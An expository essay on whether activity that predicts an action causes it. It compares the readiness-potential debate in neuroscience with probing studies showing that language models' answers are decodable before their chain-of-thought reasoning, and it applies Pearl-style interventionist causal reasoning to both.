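# Does Activity That Predicts an Action Cause It? The Readiness Potential and Probes of Neural Networks

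## Two experiments and the inference they share

The readiness potential (RP) is a slow negative shift in the voltage at the scalp that begins a second or more before a person makes a self-initiated movement. Researchers detect it by averaging the recordings from many such movements. A probe is a small statistical model, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict some property from the numbers an artificial neural network computes as it processes an input. Neuroscientists have studied the RP since the 1960s, while researchers have used probes on language models for roughly the last ten years. The two literatures have mostly developed separately, but in both, researchers have found activity inside a system that predicts what the system will do and have taken this as evidence that the activity produces the action. Researchers in both fields still disagree about how good that evidence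 is.

### The clock and the wrist

The best-known case comes from the laboratory of Benjamin Libet, a physiologist in San Francisco. *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) compared when brain activity leading up to a voluntary movement begins with when the person first feels the wish to move. Subjects looked at the centre of a small oscilloscope screen about two metres away while a spot of light travelled round the screen's edge like the second hand of a clock. The spot completed a turn in 2.56 seconds, so each "second" on the dial lasted about 43 milliseconds (ms). Subjects let the spot go round once and then, whenever they felt like it, abruptly flexed the fingers or wrist of their right hand. In most sessions, the experimenters also asked them to "let the urge to act appear on its own", without planning when to move.

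Electrodes on the right forearm recorded the muscle's electrical activity, and the start of that activity served as time zero. An electrode on the scalp, in most sessions at the top of the head, recorded the electroencephalogram (EEG), the fluctuating voltage that brain activity produces there. A series usually had 40 movements, and a computer lined up the 40 stretches of EEG at time zero and averaged them into one curve. A few seconds after each movement, the subject reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move, a moment called the W time. Six college students took part, and five gave usable data, in 37 series of W reports.

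In 20 of those series, the subject described all 40 movements as spontaneous and the averaged curve had a clear main shift that started well before the movement. In these series the RP began on average 535 ms before the muscle became active and W came 192 ms before it, a gap of 343 ms. In the 12 series where subjects recalled having planned some of the movements, the gap was about 800 ms. In the remaining five series, subjects again reported no planning, but the main shift began only 87 ms before W. The experimenters had located this onset by eye, with a second investigator checking. When they used the area under the curve to define it, the gap in the same five series was 334 ms. The size of the gap therefore depends a good deal on how one defines the onset of a slow curve, although on average the RP came first under either definition.

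The W reports are the less reliable part of the experiment. In separate series, subjects reported when they "actually moved", and on average they placed it 86 ms before any muscle activity. When the experimenters delivered a faint pulse to the back of the hand at unpredictable times, subjects placed it 47 ms too early. Correcting W for the 47 ms error moves it to about 150 ms before movement, which widens the gap between the RP and W. Later laboratories have obtained quite different values. In *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?*, Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues (2023) review studies whose average W ranges from 74 ms to about 355 ms before movement, and they conclude that the method is inaccurate and may mislead. They also report that follow-up studies have generally confirmed the order of events, and even a W of 355 ms falls well after an RP that starts at 535 ms.

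Libet and colleagues concluded from this order that a spontaneous voluntary act usually begins unconsciously. They wrote that the brain "evidently 'decides' to initiate" the act, or at least to prepare for it, before the person can report any decision. The qualification about preparing matters because a person can prepare for an act without initiating it. They also noted that a person might consciously veto the act in the 150 to 200 ms between W and the movement, and subjects did describe urges that they had suppressed. They added that the result did not rule out conscious initiation when someone deliberates before acting.

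### Why researchers read the RP as preparation

Libet took the RP and much of its interpretation from work in Freiburg two decades earlier. *Hirnpotentialänderungen bei Willkürbewegungen und passiven Bewegungen des Menschen* (Kornhuber and Deecke, 1965) reported 94 experiments on 12 healthy subjects, with more than 100 movements in each experiment. The subjects pressed a key, squeezed a rubber ball or pulled a thread, mostly at irregular intervals. Before the movements, the voltage drifted 10 to 15 microvolts (µV) in the negative direction.

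That is a very small signal. The alpha rhythm, a regular oscillation in the EEG, was often five times as large, so nobody could have reliably identified the drift in a single trial. Averaging many trials preserves whatever happens before every movement. An oscillation that peaks before one movement and dips before the next largely cancels, and the amplitude that remains is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials. Kornhuber and Deecke give an example in which averaging 200 movements reduced an alpha rhythm of 55 µV to 3.6 µV. Oscillations with purely random timing would have left 3.4 µV.

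An experimenter who wants to average the response to a flash of light knows when the flash will come, but nobody knows in advance when a person will spontaneously move. Kornhuber and Deecke therefore stored the EEG on magnetic tape, found each movement, and analysed the tape backwards from there. In *Readiness for Movement* (1989), they recall that at first they did this by turning the tape over.

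Several findings from the 1965 experiments tied the drift to voluntary action. It began on average 1 to 1.5 seconds before muscle activity, though the lead ranged from 0.4 to 4 seconds across experiments. It was usually missing when the experimenter moved the subject's hand. It was largest over the movement-related region on the side of the brain opposite the moving hand. It also grew when subjects engaged with the task and shrank when they became indifferent. Kornhuber and Deecke rejected the name "expectancy wave", which another group had given to a similar potential, because their subjects were not waiting for anything. They thought the process belonged with those that a person experiences as readiness to act. By 1989 they described the RP without qualification as the sign of "planning, preparation, and initiation of volitional acts".

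These are decent reasons for connecting the RP with voluntary movement rather than with the mere motion of a limb, but they do not show that the RP starts the movement. They all concern when the RP appears, and no one in any experiment altered the RP to see what happened to the movement. One result in the 1965 paper is also slightly awkward for the claim that the RP starts movement. When the experimenter moved the subject's hand rhythmically and the subject was paying attention, a similar drift could appear before movements that the subject did not initiate. Kornhuber and Deecke suspected that the subject was actively yielding to the pull. Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *What Is the Readiness Potential?*, add that some later studies found RPs in decision tasks with no motor activity. They favour a different account, in which the curve arises from random fluctuations that happen to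 accumulate to a threshold. Libet and colleagues had anticipated a model of that kind and answered that something must still set off the climb at the onset of the RP.

### The colon before the reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As Keller and Eisenmann (2026) explain in *Understanding Large Language Models*, the network converts each token of the text so far into a list of numbers, then passes the lists through a series of processing stages called layers, which adjust each list based on the earlier text. The list for "bat" may at first carry information about both animals and sport, then lose the information about animals if "baseball" appeared earlier. A last step turns the final numbers into probabilities for the next token. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. In the usual design,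 each layer adds its result to a running total, so researchers can record this total after any layer and at any position in the text.

A single activation rarely means much, so researchers often look at directions. A direction is a weighted sum of activations, which gives one number that researchers can read or change. Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that models sometimes encode recognisable concepts as directions.

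Many models also write out a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. This passage can look like a record of how the model reached the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether the answer might already be fixed before the chain of thought begins. They gave five fairly small models questions with two possible answers, such as whether the sentence "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the model's activations at the final colon, when it had processed the whole question but had not yet written any reasoning. They then let the model reason and noted whether it answered yes or no.

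To build the probe for each task, the researchers took 500 questions and averaged the activations at the colon over all the questions that the model later answered with yes. They did the same for no, then subtracted the no average from the yes average to get a direction that points from no towards yes. They then scored 500 new questions by how closely each one's activations lined up with that direction. The score has to predict the model's own eventual answer, right or wrong. The two answers appeared in random order as options A and B, and the researchers labelled each case by the answer's meaning, so a preference for one letter would not help the probe.

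On most tasks, the probe's AUC was above 0.9. (The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen yes case higher than a randomly chosen no case; guessing gives 0.5.) The eventual answer was therefore decodable, meaning that recorded activity predicted it better than chance on data not used to fit the probe.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result for a different choice, whether a model will call an external tool such as a search function. They ask whether a model thinks and then decides, or whether it might "decide first and then think". Libet asked the same question about the urge to act, whether people feel it and then decide or decide first and then feel it.

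### The argument in premises

Neither Libet nor the probing studies write their reasoning out as a formal argument, and the probing studies do not rest everything on it. But the step from prediction to production has the same shape in both cases:

1. The activity comes before the action.
2. The activity predicts the action.
3. Therefore the activity initiates the action, or the system uses the activity to produce it.

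Premise 1 is interesting largely because the activity precedes more than the action. The RP starts before the felt wish to move, and the activations at the colon come before the written reasoning. We would naturally credit the wish or the reasoning with the action. Showing that the activity came before them does not show that it caused the action, even though the order makes it look like the real source.

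Premise 2 is much stronger for the network than for the brain. Cox and colleagues predicted answers to questions their probe had never met, whereas Libet and colleagues looked back from movements that had already happened. A curve that reliably precedes movements in averaged EEG need not let anyone predict a movement from the EEG as it comes in. Schurger and colleagues report that attempts to do this in real time, by detecting individual RPs, succeeded only modestly better than chance. The predictions also differ in content, since the RP bears on whether and when a person will move, while the probe bears on which of two answers a model will give when it has to choose.

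The conclusion has two halves because neuroscientists speak of initiation, while for a network the more useful notion is causal use, meaning that the system's normal output depends on the information a feature carries, so changing the feature would change the output accordingly. Both halves are claims about what produces the action, and they are separate from two questions usually raised alongside them. The first is whether free will requires conscious initiation. Many people believe it does, and therefore took Libet's result to threaten free will, but this is a philosophical question that the causal role of the RP does not settle. The second is whether a conscious intention, the state that W is supposed to date, has effects of its own. Some researchers have argued that it arrives too late to be among the causes of the movement.

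Premises 1 and 2 could both be true and the conclusion false, because something earlier might cause the activity and, by a separate route, the action. Libet and colleagues supposed that the RP and the felt wish are "features of the same underlying process", and their recordings don't rule out the same relation between the RP and the movement. A possible common cause is easier to identify in a language model. The wording of a question might leave a readable trace at the colon but determine the answer through other activations. The probe would then predict the answer well from a trace that the model never uses.

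Some researchers who build probes choose their words with this in mind. *How Much is Left?* (2026), on probes that predict how much text a model has still to write, avoids the word "plan" because the results do not show that the model uses the estimate. Cox and colleagues and Esakkiraja and colleagues do make causal claims, but they also altered the activations and observed what the models then did. Libet had no comparable way of changing the RP, so his claim that it initiates the movement rested on its timing and on how earlier researchers had interpreted it.

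## What it takes for a predictor to be a cause

Many scientists and statisticians hold that one thing causes another if altering the first in the right way would alter the second. They therefore test a suspected cause by changing it, which Libet could not do with the RP. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer. Low atmospheric pressure makes the needle fall and also brings a storm, so the needle predicts the storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not change the weather.

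Judea Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, uses two probabilities to express the difference between predicting and causing. Let N be some neural activity and M the movement. P(M given N) is the proportion of occasions with N on which M occurs when nobody interferes. P(M given do(N)) is the proportion of occasions on which M would occur if something outside the system made N happen every time.

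Pearl calculates the second quantity from a model in which each variable has one equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and some background factors. To work out the effect of do(N), he replaces the equation for N with "N occurs" and leaves every other equation alone. N then no longer depends on its original causes, so any remaining dependence of M on N must run from N to M. N is a cause of M, in the basic sense, if P(M given do(N)) differs from P(M given do(no N)).

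Real experiments rarely remove an equation this cleanly. The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock therefore list four conditions that an intervention on N must meet before it can show whether N causes M. It must control N completely, so that N's usual causes no longer affect it. It must not influence M by a route that bypasses N. A drug trial breaks this rule if being handed the pill helps the patients while the drug does nothing. The intervention also must not have a cause that affects M by some other route. An experimenter who sets a barometer's needle to match the air pressure breaks this rule, because the air pressure also affects the weather. Finally, the intervention must leave M's other causes unchanged, except those through which N acts.

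These conditions use causal terms, so they do not reduce causation to anything simpler. But an experimenter can check most of them without already knowing whether N affects M. They also do not require a person to intervene, so a natural event can count as an intervention if it has the right causal history.

### Two systems with the same record

Suppose a hidden state C is on half the time. When C is on, N and M each occur with probability 0.9, independently of each other. When C is off, each occurs with probability 0.1. N has no effect on M.

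N and M then occur together on 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41 of all occasions. N occurs on half of all occasions, so P(M given N) is 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. The same arithmetic gives 0.18 for P(M given no N). N predicts M well because C is probably on when N occurs.

If we force N to occur every time, C is still on half the time and M still depends only on C, so M occurs with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The probability is also 0.5 if we prevent N.

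A second system has no C. N occurs by itself half the time, and M follows with probability 0.82 if N has occurred and 0.18 if it has not. Forcing N raises the probability of M to 0.82, and preventing N lowers it to 0.18.

| | C drives both N and M | N drives M |
|---|---|---|
| P(M given N) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| P(M given no N) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| P(M given do(N)) | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| P(M given do(no N)) | 0.5 | 0.18 |

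Someone who records only N and M cannot tell the two systems apart. In both, N and M occur together on 41% of occasions, N alone on 9%, M alone on 9%, and neither on 41%. More recordings would only make these estimates more precise. A third system, in which M produces N, could give the same percentages. The premise that the activity always precedes the action rules out this third system, but it doesn't rule out C, which precedes both.

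If a researcher recorded C, she would find that when C is on, M occurs 90% of the time whether or not N does, so N no longer appears to influence M. She could then average over the two states of C and get 0.5 without forcing anything, but she would have to assume that no other hidden state affects both N and M. Pearl's general principle is that every causal conclusion depends on some causal assumption that observation alone cannot test.

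The same comparison applies to a language model if N is the activity along some direction and M is the answer "yes". A probe estimates something like P(M given N), while the claim that the model uses that activity to produce the answer is about P(M given do(N)).

### Four ways to predict a movement without starting it

The first system in the table has a common cause, C. For example, restlessness might change a person's EEG and separately make her more likely to move. In that case, the EEG change would not have started the movement.

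The mistake is smaller when N is a by-product. Pearl's example is a disease and its symptoms, where treating a symptom need not cure the disease. A diagram of this looks like a common cause, with arrows from the disease to the symptom and to its other effects, but here N is a sign of the process that produces M. The RP is a by-product, since nobody thinks that the voltage at an electrode moves the hand. When neuroscientists call the RP a cause, they must mean the brain activity that generates the voltage, and that activity could be a cause even though the voltage is not.

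N can also be an early correlate of a later cause. An orchestra tunes before a concert, but the conductor's downbeat starts the music, and having the players tune at another time would not make a concert happen. Similarly, some neural activity might regularly appear a second before a movement, while a different event much closer to the movement triggers it. A researcher who used the early activity to date the start of the action would then be wrong about both what started it and when.

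Finally, N may be a background condition that makes the action more likely. Dry grass makes a fire more likely, and wetting the grass would prevent many fires, so dryness passes the intervention test and is a cause, even though a spark starts the fire. This possibility complicates research on the RP because a successful intervention would not rule it out. If raising N made movements more frequent, N would be a cause of some kind, but showing that N initiates movements would require further evidence about timing. If N were only a background condition, keeping it high would produce more movements, but something else would determine when each one occurred.

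### Necessary, sufficient, contributing and redundant causes

Saying that N causes M doesn't specify how much M depends on N. N is necessary if M never happens without it, so that P(M given do(no N)) is 0, and sufficient if M always follows it, so that P(M given do(N)) is 1. In the second system of the table, N is neither, although M depends only on N and chance.

Observation can refute both of these strong claims, although it cannot establish the weaker claim that N has some effect. A single movement without N shows that N is not necessary, provided that the recording would have detected N, and a single N without a movement shows that N is not sufficient. For the RP, these tests require single trials, because an individual movement cannot depend on an average over 40 movements. According to the review in *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, the voltage shifts negative before about two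 thirds of button presses and positive before the other third. If that is right, a negative shift is not necessary for a movement. Schurger and colleagues go further and question whether the RP reflects a real signal with effects of its own.

*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* also bears on whether the RP is necessary for action. It found a clear RP in the last 500 ms before movements that expressed arbitrary decisions, but before movements that expressed deliberate ones, the average voltage did not differ significantly from zero. This is only weak evidence that the RP was absent before deliberate decisions. The Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an RP with how well they fit no RP, were 0.47 for hard deliberate decisions and 0.97 for easy ones, and values that close to 1 do not strongly favour either.

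A more direct test of necessity would be to remove the RP and see whether people can still move. In *Suppress Me if You Can*, participants received feedback on the size of their RP after every self-initiated movement and tried to find a way to keep it small. The study found no evidence that anyone could. This result would be expected if the RP were a necessary step, but also if it were a by-product that people cannot control. Because the RP did not shrink, the experiment could not test whether people can move without it.

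Pearl also defines a graded version of necessity for individual cases. The probability of necessity is the probability that M would not have occurred without N, given that in fact both occurred. Courts ask a question of this kind when they decide whether a drug harmed a particular plaintiff. If N never prevents M, Pearl's formula is

PN = [P(M given N) − P(M given no N)] / P(M given N) + [P(M given no N) − P(M given do(no N))] / P(N and M).

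The first term uses only observations, and the second corrects it for common causes. In both systems the first term is 0.64 / 0.82, or about 0.78. When N drives M, the correction is zero and the total stays at about 0.78, so most movements that follow N would not have happened without it. When C drives both, the correction is (0.18 − 0.5) / 0.41, or about −0.78, and the total is exactly zero.

A contributing cause affects M along at least one route, but its total effect can still be zero. Suppose N promotes M directly with strength *a*, and also changes another activity Z with strength *b*, which affects M with strength *c*. If these effects add up, the total effect of N is *a* + *bc*. When *bc* equals −*a*, changing N does not change M. An experimenter would have to hold Z fixed while varying N to find the direct effect.

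Redundancy can hide a cause in a similar way. In the encyclopedia's example, one group of genes produces a trait, and a second group becomes active only if the first is inactive. Disabling the first group changes nothing visible, because the second takes over. A geneticist can reveal the first group's effect by holding the second group inactive before disabling the first. The same precaution matters when researchers remove some activity from a brain or a neural network. If behaviour doesn't change, the activity may have done nothing, or the system may have had a backup.

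### Breathing and the readiness potential

A dispute over breathing shows how easily a third variable can produce an apparent influence on the RP. In *Breathing is coupled with voluntary action and the cortical readiness potential*, Park, Barnoud and colleagues (2020) recorded EEG and breathing from 52 people who pressed a button when they chose, 20 in a version of Kornhuber and Deecke's task and 32 in Libet's. People tended to press while breathing out. For 49 of the 52, the average point in the breathing cycle at which they pressed was during expiration, and nearly all said they hadn't noticed the connection. When people instead pressed in response to a green dot, the timing no longer depended on breathing.

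The RP also seemed to be smaller when people breathed out than when they breathed in. Park and colleagues proposed that breathing is an important source of the background brain activity from which the RP arises.

In September 2026, Jeay-Bizot, Chishti and colleagues, a group that includes Aaron Schurger, published a different explanation in *No evidence for modulation of the readiness potential by respiratory phase*. They attribute the apparent link between breathing and the RP to how the original analysis sorted the data. Park and colleagues had taken the four seconds of EEG before each press, divided the breathing cycle into six phases, and averaged the voltage within each phase. But the RP grows as the press approaches. If people tend to press while breathing out, they will also tend to be breathing out just before the press, when the RP is largest. The average voltage will then differ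 between phases even if breathing has no influence on the RP.

The time left until the press therefore plays the role of C in the worked example. It matters because the researchers analysed only stretches of data that ended in a press, which is called selection on the outcome. It doesn't physically cause the voltage, since a press cannot affect what came before it.

To check the explanation, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues simulated recordings in which breathing could not affect the RP. Every trial had a four-second breathing cycle and the same RP, which went in a straight line from zero to −4 µV over the two seconds before the press. Half the trials ended in the last phase of expiration, and a tenth ended in each of the other five phases. In a trial that ends exactly when expiration does, the last phase of expiration fills the final 0.67 seconds, where the voltage averages about −3.3 µV. The first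 phase of inspiration comes more than three seconds before the press, when the voltage is still zero. When they applied the original method to these trials, they found a link between breathing and the RP, although the simulation contained none.

They also collected new recordings from 17 people, who each completed 100 trials of Libet's task. People again pressed more often while breathing out (p = 0.003), as Shibata and Ohira (2026) also found in *Respiratory and Cardiac Phase Coupling With Voluntary Actions Across Motor Tasks*, although the effect was small. The original method indicated a link with the RP in both the old and new recordings (p < 0.001 in each).

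The corrected method sorts whole trials by the breathing phase at the moment of the press and compares their average voltage over the two seconds before it, so every group covers the same stretch of time. With this method, the link was no longer significant in the new data (p = 0.27). In the original data it was close to significance (p = 0.059), but removing outliers raised the p-value to 0.59.

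A non-significant result does not show that there is no effect, so Jeay-Bizot and colleagues also compared each person's trials near their preferred breathing phase with the rest. The original data were 4.7 times as probable if the two sets of RPs were the same as if they differed, and the new data were 3.3 times as probable. Statisticians usually call ratios of this size moderate evidence, in this case that the RPs were the same.

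The confound should make the RP look larger during expiration, but Park and colleagues reported a smaller one, and the peak in the simulation fell at a different phase from the peak in either set of real recordings. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues address this mismatch in a supplement on outliers and normalisation. They found that either changing the normalisation or correcting for outliers removed the original result. The case against the reported link is therefore strong, even if the simulation does not reproduce the link's exact shape.

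Jeay-Bizot and colleagues say that neither study tests whether breathing has a causal effect on the RP. They argue that a real effect would ordinarily produce some correlation. That is reasonable, though the correlation could be hidden if breathing affected the RP by several routes that cancelled out, or by noise if the effect were small. RPs should also differ between breathing phases if breathing affects when people move and the size of the RP reflects what affects the timing. They did not differ, which might mean that the RP has no causal role in the timing, or only that the effect of breathing is too small to detect in EEG.

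In a 2026 intervention experiment, Sandoval, Suh and colleagues instructed people to move during particular phases of breathing and reported that the phase changed the RP. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues object that the instruction changed other things too. Deliberate control of breathing engages the supplementary motor area, which many researchers regard as a source of the RP, so the instruction could alter the RP even if the breathing phase had no effect. Breathing in also takes less time than breathing out, which may have put people under time pressure, and time pressure is known to affect the RP. Both routes bypass the supposed cause, as in the drug trial where handing over the pill produced the effect. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues suggest a cleaner experiment that would shift people's natural breathing rhythm without their noticing.

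## Whether the readiness potential is an effect of averaging backwards from movement

Kornhuber and Deecke averaged only stretches of EEG that ended in a movement. Averaging stretches selected this way can produce a smooth rise before movement, even if the activity in each one drifts up and down at random.

Suppose some brain activity fluctuates slowly around a level of about 3, and a person presses a button whenever the activity reaches 10. The table gives invented values for the two and a half seconds before each of four presses.

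| | 2.5 s before | 2 s | 1.5 s | 1 s | 0.5 s | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First press | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Second press | 1 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Third press | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Fourth press | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Average | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

The average rises smoothly and ever more steeply, although the activity did not rise like that before any of the four presses. Before the first press, it fell for a second and then climbed. Before the second press, it climbed, dipped and climbed again. The average is smooth because the activity is always at 10 when the person presses and never changes by more than 4 in half a second. Half a second before each press, it must therefore have been at least 6. Two seconds before, it could have been at almost any level, so the average at that point is close to the usual level of 3.

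This kind of activity is autocorrelated, meaning that each value resembles the ones just before it. If the values were independent, the average would stay at 3 until the press.

The activity might also have reached 8 many times and then fallen back. The average would not include those episodes, because no press followed them. In this example, no special process starts about two seconds before each press and leads up to it, but a researcher who saw only the averaged curve might conclude that one does.

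### The stochastic accumulator

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, turned this idea into a model of Libet's task. They started from a common model of perceptual decisions, in which the brain adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold. A person in Libet's task has no evidence about when to move. Schurger and colleagues therefore replaced the evidence with a weak, constant input, which represents the person's knowledge that they are supposed to move at some point. In each small step of time, the running total x changes by

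Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt.

I is the constant input. The leak, k, drains a fixed proportion of x per second, so x loses more when it is high. ξ is a new random number at each step, with an average of zero, and c sets the size of this noise. Each step lasts Δt, one thousandth of a second. The noise term contains a square root because random steps partly cancel, so the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of time. Each trial starts with x at zero, and the simulated person moves when x first reaches the threshold.

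The fitted values were I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.298, with c fixed at 0.1. With these values, the constant input cannot trigger a movement by itself, because it raises x only to I/k = 0.22, where the leak balances it. The noise makes x fluctuate around that level with a standard deviation of c/√(2k) = 0.1. The threshold is only 0.078 higher, so a moderate upward fluctuation is enough to reach it, and this usually happens within seconds.

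Schurger and colleagues had 16 people press a button in Libet's task, 50 times each. They chose I, k and the threshold so that the spread of simulated waiting times matched that of the real ones. Keeping those values, they averaged the simulated totals backwards from the moment they crossed the threshold, and reversed the sign because the RP is a negative voltage. From 3 seconds to 150 ms before the press, the resulting curve closely matched the average RP of the 14 people who had one, accounting for 96% of its variation over time (r² = 0.96).

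The match is impressive because the parameters came from behaviour alone, and nearby values fitted the RP less well. But r² would be high for any two curves that rise smoothly and accelerate towards the same point. The model also omits some patterns in when people pressed. Long waits tended to follow long waits, and people slightly preferred to press when the spot was in the lower half of the clock.

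Schurger and colleagues did not try to fit the last 150 ms before movement because they think activity crosses the threshold at about the start of that period. Activity then becomes stronger on the side of the brain opposite the moving hand, and the pathway from the motor cortex to the spinal cord becomes more excitable. They regard the crossing as the commitment to move, after which the action will follow unless something unusual intervenes. The average W time in their experiment was 152 ms before the press. If they are right, people feel the urge to move at about the time their brains commit to moving, and the onset of the readiness potential, which Libet found long before W, does not mark a decision.

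In their 2021 review, Schurger and colleagues call this a late-decision account. An early-decision account puts the decision at the point where the RP leaves its baseline. They add that if the build-up is curved, it fades gradually into the past, so there is no principled reason to say it begins at one moment rather than another.

The 2012 model shows why. Once x has settled around 0.22, a deviation from that level shrinks on average to 61% of its size in one second. The average deviation shrinks at the same rate going backwards in time. If x is at the threshold now, on average it was 61% as far above 0.22 one second ago, 37% two seconds ago and 14% four seconds ago. The exact figures differ slightly because x must not have reached the threshold earlier. An experimenter looking for the start of this curve will place it where the curve rises above the noise that remains after averaging. Averaging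 more trials reduces that noise, so it could make the RP seem to begin earlier.

The 2012 model used independent random numbers as noise and relied on the accumulator to smooth them. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, points out that noise in the brain is itself autocorrelated, and uses autocorrelated noise in a new version of the model. This version also treats the RP as the average input to the accumulator instead of the average total. It predicts that the RP will have a different shape after long waits than after short ones, and that W will come earlier after long waits. Both predictions held, although the test used the 2012 recordings and not a new group of people.

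### Interrupting people who are waiting to move

The 2012 experiment also tested a prediction about moments when people were not about to move. After the ordinary trials, the same people did another 150 in which they had to press the button as fast as possible if they heard a click. The click was equally likely to come at any time within roughly the range of that person's waiting times, so nobody could prepare for it. If the person pressed before the click, the trial ended as usual.

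In the model, a click adds a steep ramp to x. If x is already high, the ramp takes it to the threshold sooner and the response is faster. Because x changes slowly, if it is high when the click comes, it has probably been high for some time. Fast responses should therefore follow a slow negative drift in the EEG that starts well before the click. If the RP were a process that begins only after the brain has decided to move, an unpredictable click would seldom come during an RP.

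Schurger and colleagues compared the fastest third of each person's responses with the slowest third, using data from 13 people. They measured the voltage at the electrode where that person's RP was largest. In the half second before the click, the voltage was more negative when the response was fast than when it was slow (p < 0.005).

They considered two other explanations. People might already have been about to press when some of the clicks came. They had asked people to say "coincidence" whenever this happened, and they removed those trials, about 4% of the total. People might also have grown steadily readier to move as a trial went on, in which case fast responses would cluster late in the trial. But fast and slow responses were spread similarly over the trial (p = 0.64).

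This is good evidence that slow negative shifts occur when no movement is imminent and that they precede faster responses. It is weaker evidence that the shifts cause the faster responses, because the experimenters controlled the click but not the voltage before it. Alertness, for example, might affect both the voltage and the response speed. The voltage was almost as negative before responses of intermediate speed as before the fastest ones, so the main contrast was between the slowest third and the rest. Lapses of attention could produce that pattern, so it fits the alertness explanation fairly well. Schurger and colleagues say that their study shows the RP could reflect spontaneous activity but does not prove that it does.

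### Two claims behind the word "artefact"

Critics and supporters of the stochastic model often describe it as the view that the RP is an artefact. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) write in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* that, on this account, the RP is "an artefact of biased sampling and averaging of neural noise". The word "artefact" conflates two claims, and the model supports only one of them.

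In the model, the activity behind the RP does influence movement, contrary to the first claim. Raising x by 0.05 at an arbitrary moment would tend to make it reach the threshold sooner, so the person would tend to move earlier. Lowering x would tend to delay the movement. By the interventionist standard, x is therefore a cause of when the movement happens, and its fluctuations make some waits longer than others.

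The second claim, which is true in the model, is that the start of the averaged ramp marks neither a decision nor the beginning of preparation for that particular movement. Two seconds before a press, x may be slightly higher than usual, but it could easily have fallen back, as it does on many other occasions. We identify this rise as the beginning of a movement only because we know that a movement followed.

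Schurger and colleagues may have encouraged the confusion by calling the causal role of the build-up "incidental". They mean that the build-up is not directed at producing a movement, which is the second claim. The averaged curve is an artefact in the limited sense that its smooth shape need not occur before any single movement, but the activity that was averaged may still have causal effects.

Libet took the onset of the RP as the time when the brain "decides". The model undermines this conclusion, because if it is right, a decision has not yet happened when the curve begins. But the activity behind the RP would still help to determine when people move, so the model does not show that Libet was wrong to look for a cause there.

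### How much of the rise comes from noise

Many summaries of the model mention only the fluctuations. In *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) argue that this leaves out the larger part of the input. They simulated 10,000 trials with the 2012 parameters and added up how much the constant input and the noise had each contributed by the time x reached the threshold. On average, the constant input contributed 0.7 and the noise contributed zero. (The total exceeds the threshold of 0.298 because the leak removed the rest.) In many trials the noise's net contribution was negative. This was typical of long waits, where the noise had kept x low and raised it slightly only at the end.

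They compare this to a strong person who leans on a stuck door and nearly opens it. A much weaker person then rattles the door slightly, and it opens. Both were needed, but the strong person did most of the pushing.

The comparison of 0.7 with zero is weak evidence about how much the noise matters, because noise that averages zero will contribute about zero on average however important it is, as Bogler and colleagues partly acknowledge. A better test is to remove each part in turn. Without the constant input, x takes implausibly long to reach the threshold, while without the noise, x stops at 0.22 and the person never moves. Above 0.22, the leak removes more than the constant input adds, so only noise can carry x over the last quarter of the distance to the threshold.

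The constant input and the noise also explain different things. Schurger and colleagues give the example of someone reading a newspaper with a cup of coffee within reach. The wish to drink the coffee explains why they take a sip at some point, while a fluctuation may explain why they reach for the cup now and not half a second later. Similarly, the constant input explains why people in Libet's task move at all within 20 seconds or so, and the noise explains all the differences between one wait and the next. Libet asked what initiates a movement at a particular time, and the noise matters more to that question than its net contribution suggests.

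Bogler and colleagues make another point that is harder to answer. Schurger and colleagues described the model as if the constant input first brought x close to the threshold, where x then hovered until a fluctuation took it across. But in 52.7% of the simulated trials, x crossed within five seconds, the time it would take on average to reach about 90% of its plateau. In these trials, the stretch before the crossing includes part of the initial climb. Some of the simulated RP is therefore a real, repeated rise that the constant input produces, and it would appear even without selection on the outcome.

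In the 2018 version, the constant input is stronger relative to the threshold. I is 0.1, k is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.1256, so without noise the constant input would take x towards 0.167, and x would cross the threshold after about 2.3 seconds. Noise makes the movement earlier or later but is not needed to produce it.

Bogler and colleagues also show that a model with no fluctuations during the wait can explain much the same results. In a linear ballistic accumulator, each trial begins with a random starting level and a random rate of climb, and x rises in a straight line until it reaches the threshold. Averaging these lines backwards from the crossing gives a curve that fits the RP well. The model also accounts for the interruption experiment, because it predicts faster responses to clicks that come when x is high.

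Schurger and colleagues did not observe faster responses to later clicks, but this is not a strong objection to the view that x climbs throughout the wait. A late click can only occur on a trial where the person has not yet moved, and on those trials x must have been climbing slowly, so x need not be higher, or responses faster, than at an early click.

The ballistic model is an early-decision model because the starting level and the rate fix the time of movement when the trial begins. But the onset of the RP has no special status in it, since the rise starts at the beginning of the trial, often many seconds before the averaged curve seems to leave its baseline. Bogler and colleagues argue that we cannot tell from the averaged RP and the waiting times whether chance events settle the timing during the wait or some earlier event has already settled it. They do not claim that the ballistic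 model is correct.

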